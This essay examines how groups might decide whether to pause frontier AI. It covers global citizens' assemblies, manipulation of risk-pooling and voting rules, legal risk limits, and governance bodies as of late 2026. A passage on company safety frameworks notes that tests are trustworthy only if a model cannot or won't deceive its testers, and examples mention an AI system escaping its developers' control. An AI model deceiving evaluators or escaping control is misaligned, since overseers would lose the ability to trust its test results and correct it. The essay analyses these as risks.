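A national assembly leaves out most of the people at risk, so several writers have proposed a global one. Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang suggested in Fortune (2023) that a global assembly on AI could run alongside local ones. Their precedents included the Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with a multilingual website that had five million visitors. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that by March 2025 organisers were setting up a global assembly, though it would deal with climate first.

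Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, returned to the idea in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for pacing AI development. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

They compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", where everyone does best by cooperating but will cooperate only if they trust the others to do the same. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each of two countries, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Each country should slow down if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. The countries therefore need assurance that the other will slow down more than they need a world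 government to force them.

Independent inspectors could provide some of that assurance by reporting whether companies keep to an agreed pace. But Landemore and Tang argue that inspectors can't reassure a rival government if they work for the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds. They want a witness that all sides find credible, and an assembly that no company or government controls could plausibly fill that role.

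The argument depends on both countries preferring a shared slowdown to a race. The two overconfident blocs in the earlier example preferred a race to a joint pause, so each would race even if it were certain the other would keep its promise. An assembly could help such blocs only if it first changed their beliefs or values.

A global assembly also has to work across languages and unequal power. Meta's forum included participants from five countries, but each country's group deliberated separately, so the forum didn't test whether people from different countries, such as Nigeria and Turkey, could agree. If seats were proportional to population, Americans would hold about eight of 200. That is fair if everyone's life counts equally, but the American government, which has the most direct authority over several leading developers, might ignore a body with so few Americans.

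Some campaigners are preparing for such assemblies. The Citizens' Track on AI, which wants global deliberation and community assemblies to be part of international AI governance, launched a white paper in July 2026. It then made recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it was designing community assemblies. For an assembly on superintelligence to matter, organisers would also need someone with power over the developers to promise to respond.

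### Software in the discussion

Assemblies are slow and expensive to run, and AI might help with both problems. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks AI could make structured discussion possible among tens of thousands of people, with translation and plain-language summaries of technical documents. In a passage quoted in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Landemore suggests using AI companies' own models to ask their users about AI. She points out that ChatGPT has more than a billion monthly users. However, a company whose future depended on the answers would then be running the consultation.

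Automatic summaries tend to lose uncommon views and exaggerate agreement. Weinberg imagines 10,000 people commenting on a transit plan, 200 of whom describe a problem for one immigrant neighbourhood. A summarising program might put their comments under "community impact" or leave them out. In a consultation on catastrophic risk, the lost comment could be the one that explains how a safeguard might fail. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether such programs preserve rare and dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and would bar any that fail from public use.

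People can also check how software represents them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes how Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, accepts an AI summary of a citizen's submission only after that citizen confirms it. This protects individual submissions from misrepresentation, but it doesn't stop a program from overstating what thousands of people agree on.

Chwalisz and colleagues argue that people learn to reason, listen and cope with conflict through practice, and that automation can remove the "productive friction" that provides that practice, even if the summaries it produces are perfect. They therefore distinguish between tools that replace an ability and tools that strengthen it.

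| What members do | AI that replaces it | AI that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Examine their own values | Infers a person's position from demographic data | Asks questions that help people notice tensions in their own reasoning |
| Weigh evidence | Presents ready-made conclusions | Turns dense briefings into audio or video |
| Deal with conflict | Generates a consensus without the members meeting | Points out a strong objection that the group hasn't answered |

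Chwalisz and colleagues hypothesize that exercising these abilities makes decisions more legitimate. Civic skills could matter even when a group has to make one urgent decision about AI. Someone who wanted a pause and lost would have much more reason to accept the decision if the other members had to listen to her and answer her objections than if they had only read a summary that listed her views under "safety concerns".

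## How the most optimistic or most pessimistic participants can take over the result

People who had their say and lost can still object that somebody rigged the result. A participant can manipulate a procedure while it runs, for example by exaggerating an estimate, or beforehand, by choosing who else takes part. Which participants can do this depends on the procedure, and having no procedure gives the most optimistic participants the most power.

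### When anyone can act alone

Suppose five developers could each build a system that is too dangerous to build, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one builds it is 41%. With 20 developers, it would be 88%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. Although no developer in the example is selfish or biased, the group leans towards building because the most optimistic developer decides.

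In one model, each developer's estimate of the project's value is the true value plus a random error, and a developer goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, a single developer goes ahead 16% of the time, but at least one of four does so about half the time. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Experienced bidders therefore bid less than their estimate, and developers could go ahead only if their estimate exceeds zero by a safety margin. In one version of the model, the best margin is 0.54 standard deviations for two developers and one standard deviation for four.

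*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that whether the unilateralist's curse affects agents depends on how they reason, and that people are wrong to think it affects everyone. But the safety margin works only if developers know roughly how many others face the same choice and all of them apply it, because one confident company that doesn't apply it can still build the system.

The 41% figure also depends on the developers' errors being independent. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that somebody builds would be only 10%. AI companies share many methods, so the true figure would probably fall between 10% and 41%.

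A majority vote among the five would reduce the chance of building the dangerous system to 0.9%, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those who can build can be skewed, since it leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought building was a bad idea. A vote among the companies closest to superintelligence would have this flaw.

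One objection to restraining people who act alone is that they have sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on the admission by Bostrom and colleagues that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, such as the Australian landowner who released a few rabbits in 1859 and started a plague of them. Even if most people who acted alone did good, that is little reassurance when one failure could kill everyone.

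### Vetoes and worst-case rules

If any one of the five can stop a project, rather than start one, the most pessimistic reviewer decides the outcome. When the system is safe and each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, at least one will block it 41% of the time. The group can choose a rule between these extremes by setting how many objections it takes to stop a project.

| Objections needed to stop | Chance of stopping a safe system | Chance of allowing a dangerous one |
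|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring two objections to stop a project looks attractive if allowing a dangerous system is much worse than stopping a safe one. It also limits sabotage by a reviewer who always objects. That reviewer would stop every project if one objection were enough, but with two required, an honest colleague must also object, which happens 34% of the time when the system is safe.

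A worst-case rule gives each adviser a veto, since one estimate above 10% is enough for a pause. Using the second-highest estimate instead would require two advisers to object. Among the five advisers, that estimate is 20%, so the group would still pause, but the adviser at 90% would no longer be deciding alone. If the adviser at 20% lowered their estimate to 9%, the group would proceed, even if the adviser at 90% became certain of disaster.

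### Changing one report

Pooling formulas give everyone some influence, but an adviser can increase their own by exaggerating. The table shows the effect of changing one report at a time while the other four stay the same.

| Changed report | Mean | Geometric pool | Mean of the middle three | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 5% |
| 90% becomes 99.9% | 25.2% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 5% |
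| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 5% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 23.2% | 0% | 8.7% | 5% |
| 20% becomes 25% | 24.2% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 5% |

Under the geometric pool, the pessimist can reverse the decision by reporting a risk of 99.9%, though 99.3% would be enough. The optimist can pull the pooled estimate as close to zero as they like, and reporting exactly zero makes it zero regardless of the other estimates.

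When the group uses the mean, the optimist can barely lower the result, because an estimate of 0.1% is already close to zero. Even if all three advisers who want to proceed reported zero, the mean would still be 22%. A pessimist can move the mean much further. In a group of up to nine people, one report of 100% keeps it above 10% even if everyone else reports zero.

Dropping the highest and lowest estimates stops both of these advisers, but it lets the adviser whose real estimate is 20% reverse the decision by saying 25%, a small lie that nobody could prove.

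A group using the geometric pool might reject reports below 1% or above 99%, so that a single report of zero can't force the result to zero. But the optimist would then have to say 1%, which would make the result 9.4% if everyone else reported honestly. The pessimist could still raise it to 14.4% by saying 99%.

Statisticians measure this vulnerability with the breakdown point, a concept that Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace to Frank Hampel's 1968 work. It is the largest share of the data that someone can replace with arbitrary numbers without being able to move the result as far as they like. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives a breakdown point of zero for the mean, because changing one number can move it any distance. For the median of five numbers it is two-fifths, because the median stays within the range of three of the estimates whatever the other two people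 say.

Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so one adviser in five can move the group's mean by at most 20 percentage points. The geometric pool has no such limit because it averages the logarithms of the odds, which can be arbitrarily high or low. In a group of 100, a single liar can move the mean by only one point, but a single estimate of 0% can still pull the geometric pool to zero. The mean is less safe in a group of five, where one adviser who answers 100% can push it past a 10% threshold whatever the others say.

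### When everyone exaggerates

So far only one adviser has lied, but the others can respond. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies a group that averages its members' probabilities and then divides its wealth between preparations for different futures. The members have the same values and know one another's true beliefs, but the organiser doesn't know those beliefs. Each member wants the group to act on a probability as close as possible to their own.

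If the five advisers played this game, the four lowest would report 0% and the adviser at 90% would report 100%. The mean would be 20%, and none of them could get a result they preferred by changing their own report. The group would look polarised to the organiser, with four people certain of safety and one certain of disaster, although none of them is certain of either outcome.

In that case the group pauses anyway, but exaggeration can also reverse the decision. Suppose the honest estimates are 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. Their mean is 4.6%, which favours proceeding. If everyone reports strategically, the first four report zero, the fifth reports 75%, and the mean is 15%. Whenever five strategic people all put the risk below 20%, the mean ends up equal to the highest honest estimate. A group that thinks it is averaging estimates of a rare catastrophe may therefore in effect be using the worst-case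 rule.

Chambers and colleagues found a general formula for the strategic mean when there are two possible outcomes. The strategic mean is the average a group reaches when each person misreports their estimate to pull the result toward what they really believe. For five people, it is the median of nine numbers: their five true estimates and the fixed values 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The group could use that median from the start, and then nobody would need to lie.

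### Moulin's theorem

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their estimate, whatever the others report. The ordinary median has this property when people want the group's estimate to be close to their own. The adviser at 90% wants the median to be higher than 5%, but reporting 99.9% would leave it at 5%, and reporting anything below 5% could only lower it. Likewise, the adviser at 0.1% wants a lower median but can't get one by misreporting.

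*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) considers options that lie on a line, where each person reports only a favourite point. It assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that people like a result less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Moulin proved that if a strategy-proof rule treats all members alike and never picks a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction, the rule must be a median. The rule may add fixed votes to the real ones before taking the median, as long as there are fewer fixed votes than people.

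*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) explains why the fixed votes appear. Under a strategy-proof rule, anyone whose estimate is above the result could say 100% instead without changing it, and anyone below could say 0%. The rule's results when everyone says either 0% or 100% therefore determine its results for all other estimates. With five people, the four fixed votes are the results when one, two, three or four people say 100% and the rest say 0%.

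| Four fixed votes | Result for the five advisers | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.1% | Lowest estimate |
| 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 5% | Ordinary median |
| 0%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 20% | Second-highest estimate |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 90% | Highest estimate |
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 20% | The strategic mean |

A group can therefore be as cautious as it likes without giving its members a reason to lie. But a strategy-proof rule, under which nobody gains by misreporting, can still let one member control the result. The worst-case rule is strategy-proof, yet the most pessimistic member determines its result simply by reporting honestly.

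The rule also assumes that advisers care about the number, when they may care more about the policy. Suppose the adviser at 5% believes that nobody may impose more than a 2% risk on others, and so wants to pause. By reporting 11%, this adviser raises the median to 11%, and the group pauses. The rule is still strategy-proof in Moulin's sense, since 11% is closer to the result this adviser wants, but it no longer collects honest beliefs. It also makes the middle member powerful, so anyone trying to influence the group with money or flattery would have reason to start with the adviser at 5%.

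Some disagreements don't fit on a line. In the earlier parliament of three blocs, one bloc ranked pausing first, proceeding second and slowing down last, so its preferences have two peaks when the policies are ordered by speed. When people may rank three or more options however they like, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that the only strategy-proof rule under which every option can win is to let one person decide.

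### The outlier who is right

A median limits a fanatic's influence because it doesn't depend on how far the fanatic's estimate is from the others, but this also limits the influence of a well-informed dissenter. Suppose the fifth adviser also used to say 20%, and moved to 90% after finding a flaw in the main safeguard. The median stays at 5%, while the geometric pool rises from 3.1% to 6.1% and the mean from 9.2% to 23.2%. Only the mean rises enough to trigger a pause.

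Under the median, the adviser has to use the evidence to persuade one of the three lower advisers to move above 10%. Three of the five will then be above that threshold, and the group will pause. Requiring this is reasonable if the adviser can share the evidence, but dangerous if the evidence consists of company secrets or instructions for building a weapon.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that the median estimate of a large enough group will almost certainly be right if its members judge independently, are equally able, and are each more likely than not to avoid guessing too high and more likely than not to avoid guessing too low. They call these assumptions very unrealistic. A group that knew most of its members guessed too low could correct for this by using, say, the second-highest estimate, but nobody knows whether most forecasts of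 an AI catastrophe are too low or too high.

### Threats at the bargaining table

In a bargain, participants can gain influence by changing what happens if the talks fail. Suppose two camps with equal weight are dividing a $10 million research fund, and each would have $4 million without a deal. The Nash formula then gives each camp $5 million. Suppose the first camp threatens to sue if the talks fail, which would cost it $1 million and the second camp $3 million. If the second camp believes the threat, failed talks would leave the first camp with $3 million and the second with $1 million. The formula then gives the first camp $6 million and the second $4 million, so the first camp gains $1 million without having to sue.

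An extreme estimate can make a threat more believable. The adviser at 0.1% can threaten to keep building if the talks collapse, because they estimate that building is nearly harmless, while the adviser at 90% would give up almost anything to prevent it. If the law banned building without an agreement, the optimist would need a deal instead, since in the example the optimist believes that a pause leaves a 10% risk. A mediator can remove the reward for threats by settling, before the talks begin, what will happen if they fail, although participants can still make threats while arguing over that fallback.

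### Choosing the members

Exaggeration can't move the median, but whoever appoints the advisers can move it easily.

| Change to the group | Median |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Leave out the adviser at 1% | 12.5% |
| Replace the adviser at 5% with one at 15% | 15% |
| Add two advisers at 50% | 20% |
| Add two advisers at 0.1% | 1% |

Each of the first three changes reverses the decision and could look innocent. For example, the adviser at 1% might have been absent because of a scheduling conflict. An organiser could also add two optimists in advance so that no single dissenter could change the result.

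Governments already worry about this on ordinary expert panels. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) mentions the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows their recommendations about 70% of the time. Members' conflicts of interest have caused several controversies. For AI, excluding everyone with a financial interest would remove most of the people who know how the newest systems work. A panel could still hear them as witnesses but let only the other members vote.

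Funding can bias a panel without changing anyone's mind. If a donor pays for ten research posts on catastrophic risk and two on the benefits of AI, and the organisers then invite people at random from those with relevant publications, about five in six will come from the first group. A company could bias the panel the other way by hiring sceptics. Organisers can reduce the effect by giving each school of thought a fixed share of the places, but then somebody has to decide what the schools are. An organiser can influence a citizens' assembly in a similar way by choosing its witnesses.

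### Voting on the reasons or on the decision

An organiser can also affect the result by choosing what the group votes on. Suppose three members agree that the group should pause only if an AI system could escape its developers' control and an escape would be catastrophic.

| | Could it escape? | Would an escape be catastrophic? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
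| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group pauses if its members vote on the two reasons and draw the conclusion from the results, but it proceeds if they vote directly on pausing. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views on the two reasons and on pausing contradict one another. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives a similar example about three experts on global warming.

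An organiser who wanted a pause would put these two reasons to the vote. But voting on the reasons helps those who want to proceed if any one danger is enough to justify a pause. Suppose three members each fear a different danger (loss of control, bioweapons or a dictatorship) and dismiss the other two. All three want to pause, but if they vote on each danger separately, each is rejected two to one and the group proceeds. When a group votes on reasons, an organiser can therefore favour proceeding by presenting the risk as several separate dangers, or favour a pause by presenting it as a chain of steps.

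The members can manipulate the vote too. In the first example, Member 2 believes an escape is possible but opposes a pause. If Member 2 votes no on the first question anyway, it fails two to one and there is no pause. Dietrich and List's *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007) finds that voting on the reasons is easier to manipulate than voting on the decision. If everyone cares only about the policy, the two methods lead to the same policy in equilibrium, because people adjust their answers about the reasons to get the policy they want. Members who care about getting the reasons right have no motive to adjust their answers this way.

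The dilemma also arises with probabilities. Suppose three experts each estimate the chance of an escape and the chance that an escape would be catastrophic, then multiply the two.

| | Escape | Catastrophe after an escape | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Expert 3 | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 2% |

The medians for the two steps imply a risk of 25%, but the median for the total is 2%. Nobody could manipulate the median on a single question, but when questions are linked, using medians leads to either inconsistency or manipulation. If the total is calculated from the two steps, Expert 2 could lower it from 25% to 2% by claiming that an escape has only a 4% chance. Dietrich and List's 2026 paper proves that when three or more questions constrain one another, any rule that accepts every consistent set of answers, gives consistent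 results, and treats members and competing answers alike will sometimes reward a false report.

However, a drawback of voting only on the decision is that it doesn't show the group's reasons. List describes a long-standing dispute between people who think a group owes the public its reasons and people who think agreement on a policy is enough, partly because official reasons can offend those who support the policy on other grounds. The case for giving reasons is strong for AI, because a vote on the policy alone would hide disagreements like the one between the gambler and the sceptic. A group can collect reasons without letting them mechanically determine the result, for example by voting on the policy and publishing each member's estimates alongside the outcome.

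### Paying people to be honest

Forecasting tournaments discourage exaggeration by paying for accuracy. A scoring rule sets the payment from the forecast and what then happens, and a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy. With a prize of $1,000 and a score based on squared error, the payment is

1,000 × (1 − (*r* − *x*)²),

where *r* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *r* can expect to lose 1,000 × (*r* − *p*)² compared with an honest report.

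The penalty is too small to protect a decision about AI. Raising a report from 90% to 99.9% would cost the pessimist about $10, which is little to pay for reversing a policy. Lowering one from 0.1% to 0.0001% would cost the optimist a tenth of a cent. A logarithmic score on the same scale would raise the optimist's cost to about $6.

The method fails completely for extinction. Nobody can collect a payment after everyone has died, so only the payment for survival matters, and that is 1,000 × (1 − *r*²). It is highest when *r* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. The adviser who puts the risk at 90% would therefore earn the most by reporting no risk, and under the geometric pool that one report would make the group's estimate zero. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave people to pay, but a forecaster might not expect to be among them or to care much about the money.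 Laraki and Varloot exclude payments from their own analysis because the events are too distant or their consequences too severe. The method also has a problem if the group pauses, because nobody will then find out whether proceeding would have been safe.

Organisers can avoid the wait by paying people for predicting one another's answers. If each adviser expects the others to be honest and to have useful evidence, predicting them takes some thought. But the payment rewards agreement rather than truth. The median of the other four estimates is 3%, so the adviser at 90% would lose about $757 of the $1,000 by answering honestly. A clique could also agree on a number beforehand and collect nearly the full prize. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists forecasters who want to influence the pooled result as an open problem.

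### Random selection, sealed estimates and published reasons

A lottery prevents organisers from picking members one by one, but it works only if the panel is large enough. If 40% of qualified people would put the risk above 10%, a random panel of five has a 32% chance of producing a median estimate above 10%. With 101 members, the chance is about 2%. Somebody also has to define who is qualified, and the choice between AI experts and superforecasters could itself decide the policy.

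If participants must publish their reasons, a pessimist who moves from 90% to 99.9% has to explain what changed, and a pessimist who is right gets a chance to convince the others. However, organisers often publish the estimates along with the reasons, as in a Delphi study, and a manipulator who knows the other four estimates can work out that 99.3% is enough to tip the geometric pool. It would be safer to circulate only the reasons between rounds and keep the estimates sealed until everyone has submitted a final one.

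| Procedure | Who can bend it | Best available remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | The most optimistic developer | A vote before anyone builds, including people who can't build |
| Veto or worst-case rule | The most pessimistic member | Require two objections, or use the second-highest estimate |
| Mean | Pessimists, when most estimates are low | A larger group, or a median with fixed votes |
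| Geometric pool | Anyone who reports a number near 0% or 100% | Limits on reports, which help only partly |
| Trimmed mean | Members just inside the cut | Use the median |
| Median | The middle member, and whoever appoints the panel | A large random panel and published reasons |
| Weighting by test results | Whoever picks the test questions | Let opposing sides each write half the questions |
| Bargaining | The side with the least to lose if talks fail | Fix the fallback before the talks |
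| Vote on the reasons | Members who care only about the policy, and whoever words the questions | Vote on the policy and publish the reasons |
| Votes weighted by stakes | People who overstate what they could lose | Equal votes |
| Citizens' assembly | Whoever picks the witnesses | Let each side nominate half, or run two assemblies |

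## Turning a combined judgement into a binding decision

Even a procedure that nobody can manipulate produces only an estimate or a recommendation, which companies and governments can ignore. A binding decision also requires a limit on tolerable risk, a voting threshold, a default that applies if the vote falls short, an authority that can enforce the outcome, and a date for reviewing it. For example, a law might forbid companies to train systems above a certain size unless an expert panel puts *p* below 2% and two-thirds of a citizens' assembly approve. Inspectors could shut down the data centres of companies that broke the law, and each approval would expire after a year.

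### Limits on tolerable risk

The limit on acceptable risk can't be zero. Häggström points out that even crossing a street carries a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He doesn't name his own limit, but he places it far below the current risk from AI, which he thinks is well into double-digit percentages.

Aaronson's 2% is specific enough to write into law, but lawmakers would have to decide whether it applies to each release or to all of them together. If the total risk from 35 releases has to stay within 2%, each can carry only about 0.06%. Several companies would then share the 2%, and each would want to release its system before the others used up the allowance. Unless an authority rationed it, the limit could speed up the race between them.

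Older hazardous industries already have numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

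A limit of one in 10,000 a year on each person's risk of death adds up to about 0.7% over the 74 years to 2100. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, only the adviser who estimates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe puts the risk below that limit. If it would kill a tenth of humanity, each person's risk is a tenth of the chance of catastrophe, so the advisers who estimate 1% and 5% also put the risk below the limit. A limit on individual risk can therefore permit a 5% chance of 800 million deaths, because it doesn't depend on how many people die together.

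Under a separate rule for large accidents, the British regulator considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. If the permitted chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be one in 800 billion a year. Nobody could show that a new technology meets such a limit. Aviation regulators do set a very low limit, roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but aircraft engineers can base their estimates on the measured failure rates of individual parts.

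Closing a chemical plant also removes most of its danger, while a pause in AI leaves the advisers with a 10% risk. The most useful idea to borrow from these industries may be their burden of proof. The operator of a nuclear plant has to make the case for its safety before starting it up, and Häggström wants AI developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer would have to wait.

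A project can stay below a risk limit without having people's consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, argues that consent without an individual right to opt out shouldn't be called "informed consent". Giving everyone on Earth a veto would block almost any large project, so Häggström looks instead to elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He says there have been no such elections.

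### Majorities, vetoes and defaults

The five advisers vote three to two in favour of proceeding. Whether the group proceeds depends on how many votes a decision needs and on what happens if neither option gets that many.

| Votes needed | Building stops unless the group approves it | Building continues unless the group stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Proceed | Proceed |
| 4 of 5 | Pause | Proceed |
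| 5 of 5 | Pause | Proceed |

Under a simple majority, the default matters only if there is a tie or somebody abstains. Under a higher threshold, the default decides the outcome, because neither side has four votes. The same would happen under a two-thirds threshold in the earlier example of a world that favours a pause by 56% to 44%. That world would pause if building needed approval and keep building if stopping did.

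A veto makes the default even stronger, because a single adviser can then keep it in place. The UN Security Council, for example, is one of the few bodies that can issue binding orders to states. A resolution there to halt AI development would need nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could block it.

A simple majority has the advantage of treating both options alike. The usual argument for a supermajority is that some decisions are irreversible. Building a superintelligence may be one of them, so it seems sensible to require more votes for that than for pausing. But two of the five advisers could then block construction and keep everyone exposed to the 10% risk from other causes. Delay is also irreversible for people who die of diseases that AI might have cured.

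A review date also sets a default outcome. Suppose all five advisers agree to pause for a year, and any new decision needs four votes. A year later, they are divided three to two again. Building resumes if the pause expires automatically, but the pause continues if it lasts until the group lifts it. The group could make the end of the pause depend on safety tests instead of a date, but whoever judged the tests would control the default.

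None of these thresholds protects a minority if a smaller majority can change the rules. For example, if three advisers can abolish the four-vote requirement, they can then proceed without a fourth vote.

### Who decides in late 2026

At present, AI development continues unless somebody stops it. Companies decide whether to continue under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Six of them have also signed an accord with the White House, and the European Commission can overrule companies that offer AI models in the European Union. The experts who write the International AI Safety Report and those on a new UN panel only advise governments.

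| | Whose judgements enter | How they are combined | Who can overrule the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Mainly the company's own testers | Thresholds chosen by the company | The company's leaders and board |
| White House accord | Each company and its outside auditor | No common method | A committee of the company's board |
| EU AI Act | Companies, regulators and independent experts | Officials judge each case | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
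| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts | A written synthesis that can note dissent | Governments are free to ignore it |
| UN panel | 40 experts | "Broad consensus" | Governments are free to ignore it |

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, shows how one company decided. As Häggström describes it, testers rated a model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest of these became the overall rating, so one area was enough to raise it, but a tester who disagreed with a rating had no veto. OpenAI's leaders made the final decision, and its board could reverse it. The company could also rewrite the framework, and in 2025 it removed persuasion from the list.

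Häggström objects that such testing is largely circular. The results are trustworthy only if the model can't or won't deceive its testers, which is part of what they need to find out. Testers also have to run the model inside the company before they know whether that is safe. He concludes that the procedure is, strictly speaking, useless. That seems too harsh, because if *p* is 20%, even tests that miss half of all dangerous systems make the staged plan safer than proceeding without them.

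The White House accord adds outside scrutiny. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document, signed on 29 September, that Donald Trump called "self-policing". The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to ensure that the company fixes any problems. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the signatories as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and notes that the measures could later become law.

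The four layers are voluntary for now, and none includes a number for tolerable risk. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore look for an auditor whose standards it expects to meet, much as an organiser can pick a panel's members.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring report that it is to describe the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. An executive order signed on the same day as the accord directs the government to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If American officials use the term for all AI, it will be harder to write a clear law that restricts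 only systems far more capable than people.

The EU has the strongest powers in the table. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, test them, and order a company to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. But the law sets no numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe, and the code of practice that accompanies it leaves companies to define which risks are acceptable. The Commission's authority also depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. A company could leave the European market and continue building in California, and a catastrophe there would be just as dangerous to Europeans.

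### Experts who advise but don't decide

The International AI Safety Report began at a 2023 summit in Britain. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how 96 experts, chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wrote the 2025 edition. The rules, outlined on the British government's page *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The writers try to reach a consensus, and can note dissenting views if they don't. A panel representing 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advises the chair. A government that reads the report learns what the dispute is about, but still has to choose its own *p* and its own limit.

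The UN panel has a more formal mandate and equally little power. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it publishes one "non-prescriptive" summary report a year, covering only non-military AI. Governments discuss the report at a Global Dialogue of up to two days, which ends with a summary by its two chairs. Even if all 40 panel members thought superintelligence was too dangerous to build, their report could not prescribe a ban, and a military project would be outside their remit. At a review in the session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues.

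The membership rules offer some protection against capture. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Ukraine still expressed serious reservations about the Russian expert's links to state institutions when the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

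The appointment passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach". According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The panel therefore has the support of a large majority of governments, but not of the one that could do most to enforce a limit.

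The same report, the panel's first, warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but its summary gives no probability for them. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. While they wait, the default applies and companies keep building AI systems.

The members affirm a "broad consensus", though none of them is expected to endorse every point. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects that the report smooths over disagreements that the panel's mandate also requires it to document. This is a serious fault if anyone wants to use the report in a decision, because a group choosing a policy from a range of views needs to know the range, and readers can't tell whether 39 members supported a particular warning or only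 25. Britain had urged the members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish their procedure. They have another chance in the next annual report, due for the second dialogue in May 2027 according to the panel's web page, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

### Lifting a ban by consensus

A statement organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement doesn't specify how to combine opinions within either group, who would enforce the ban, or who could overrule a finding that the conditions had been met.

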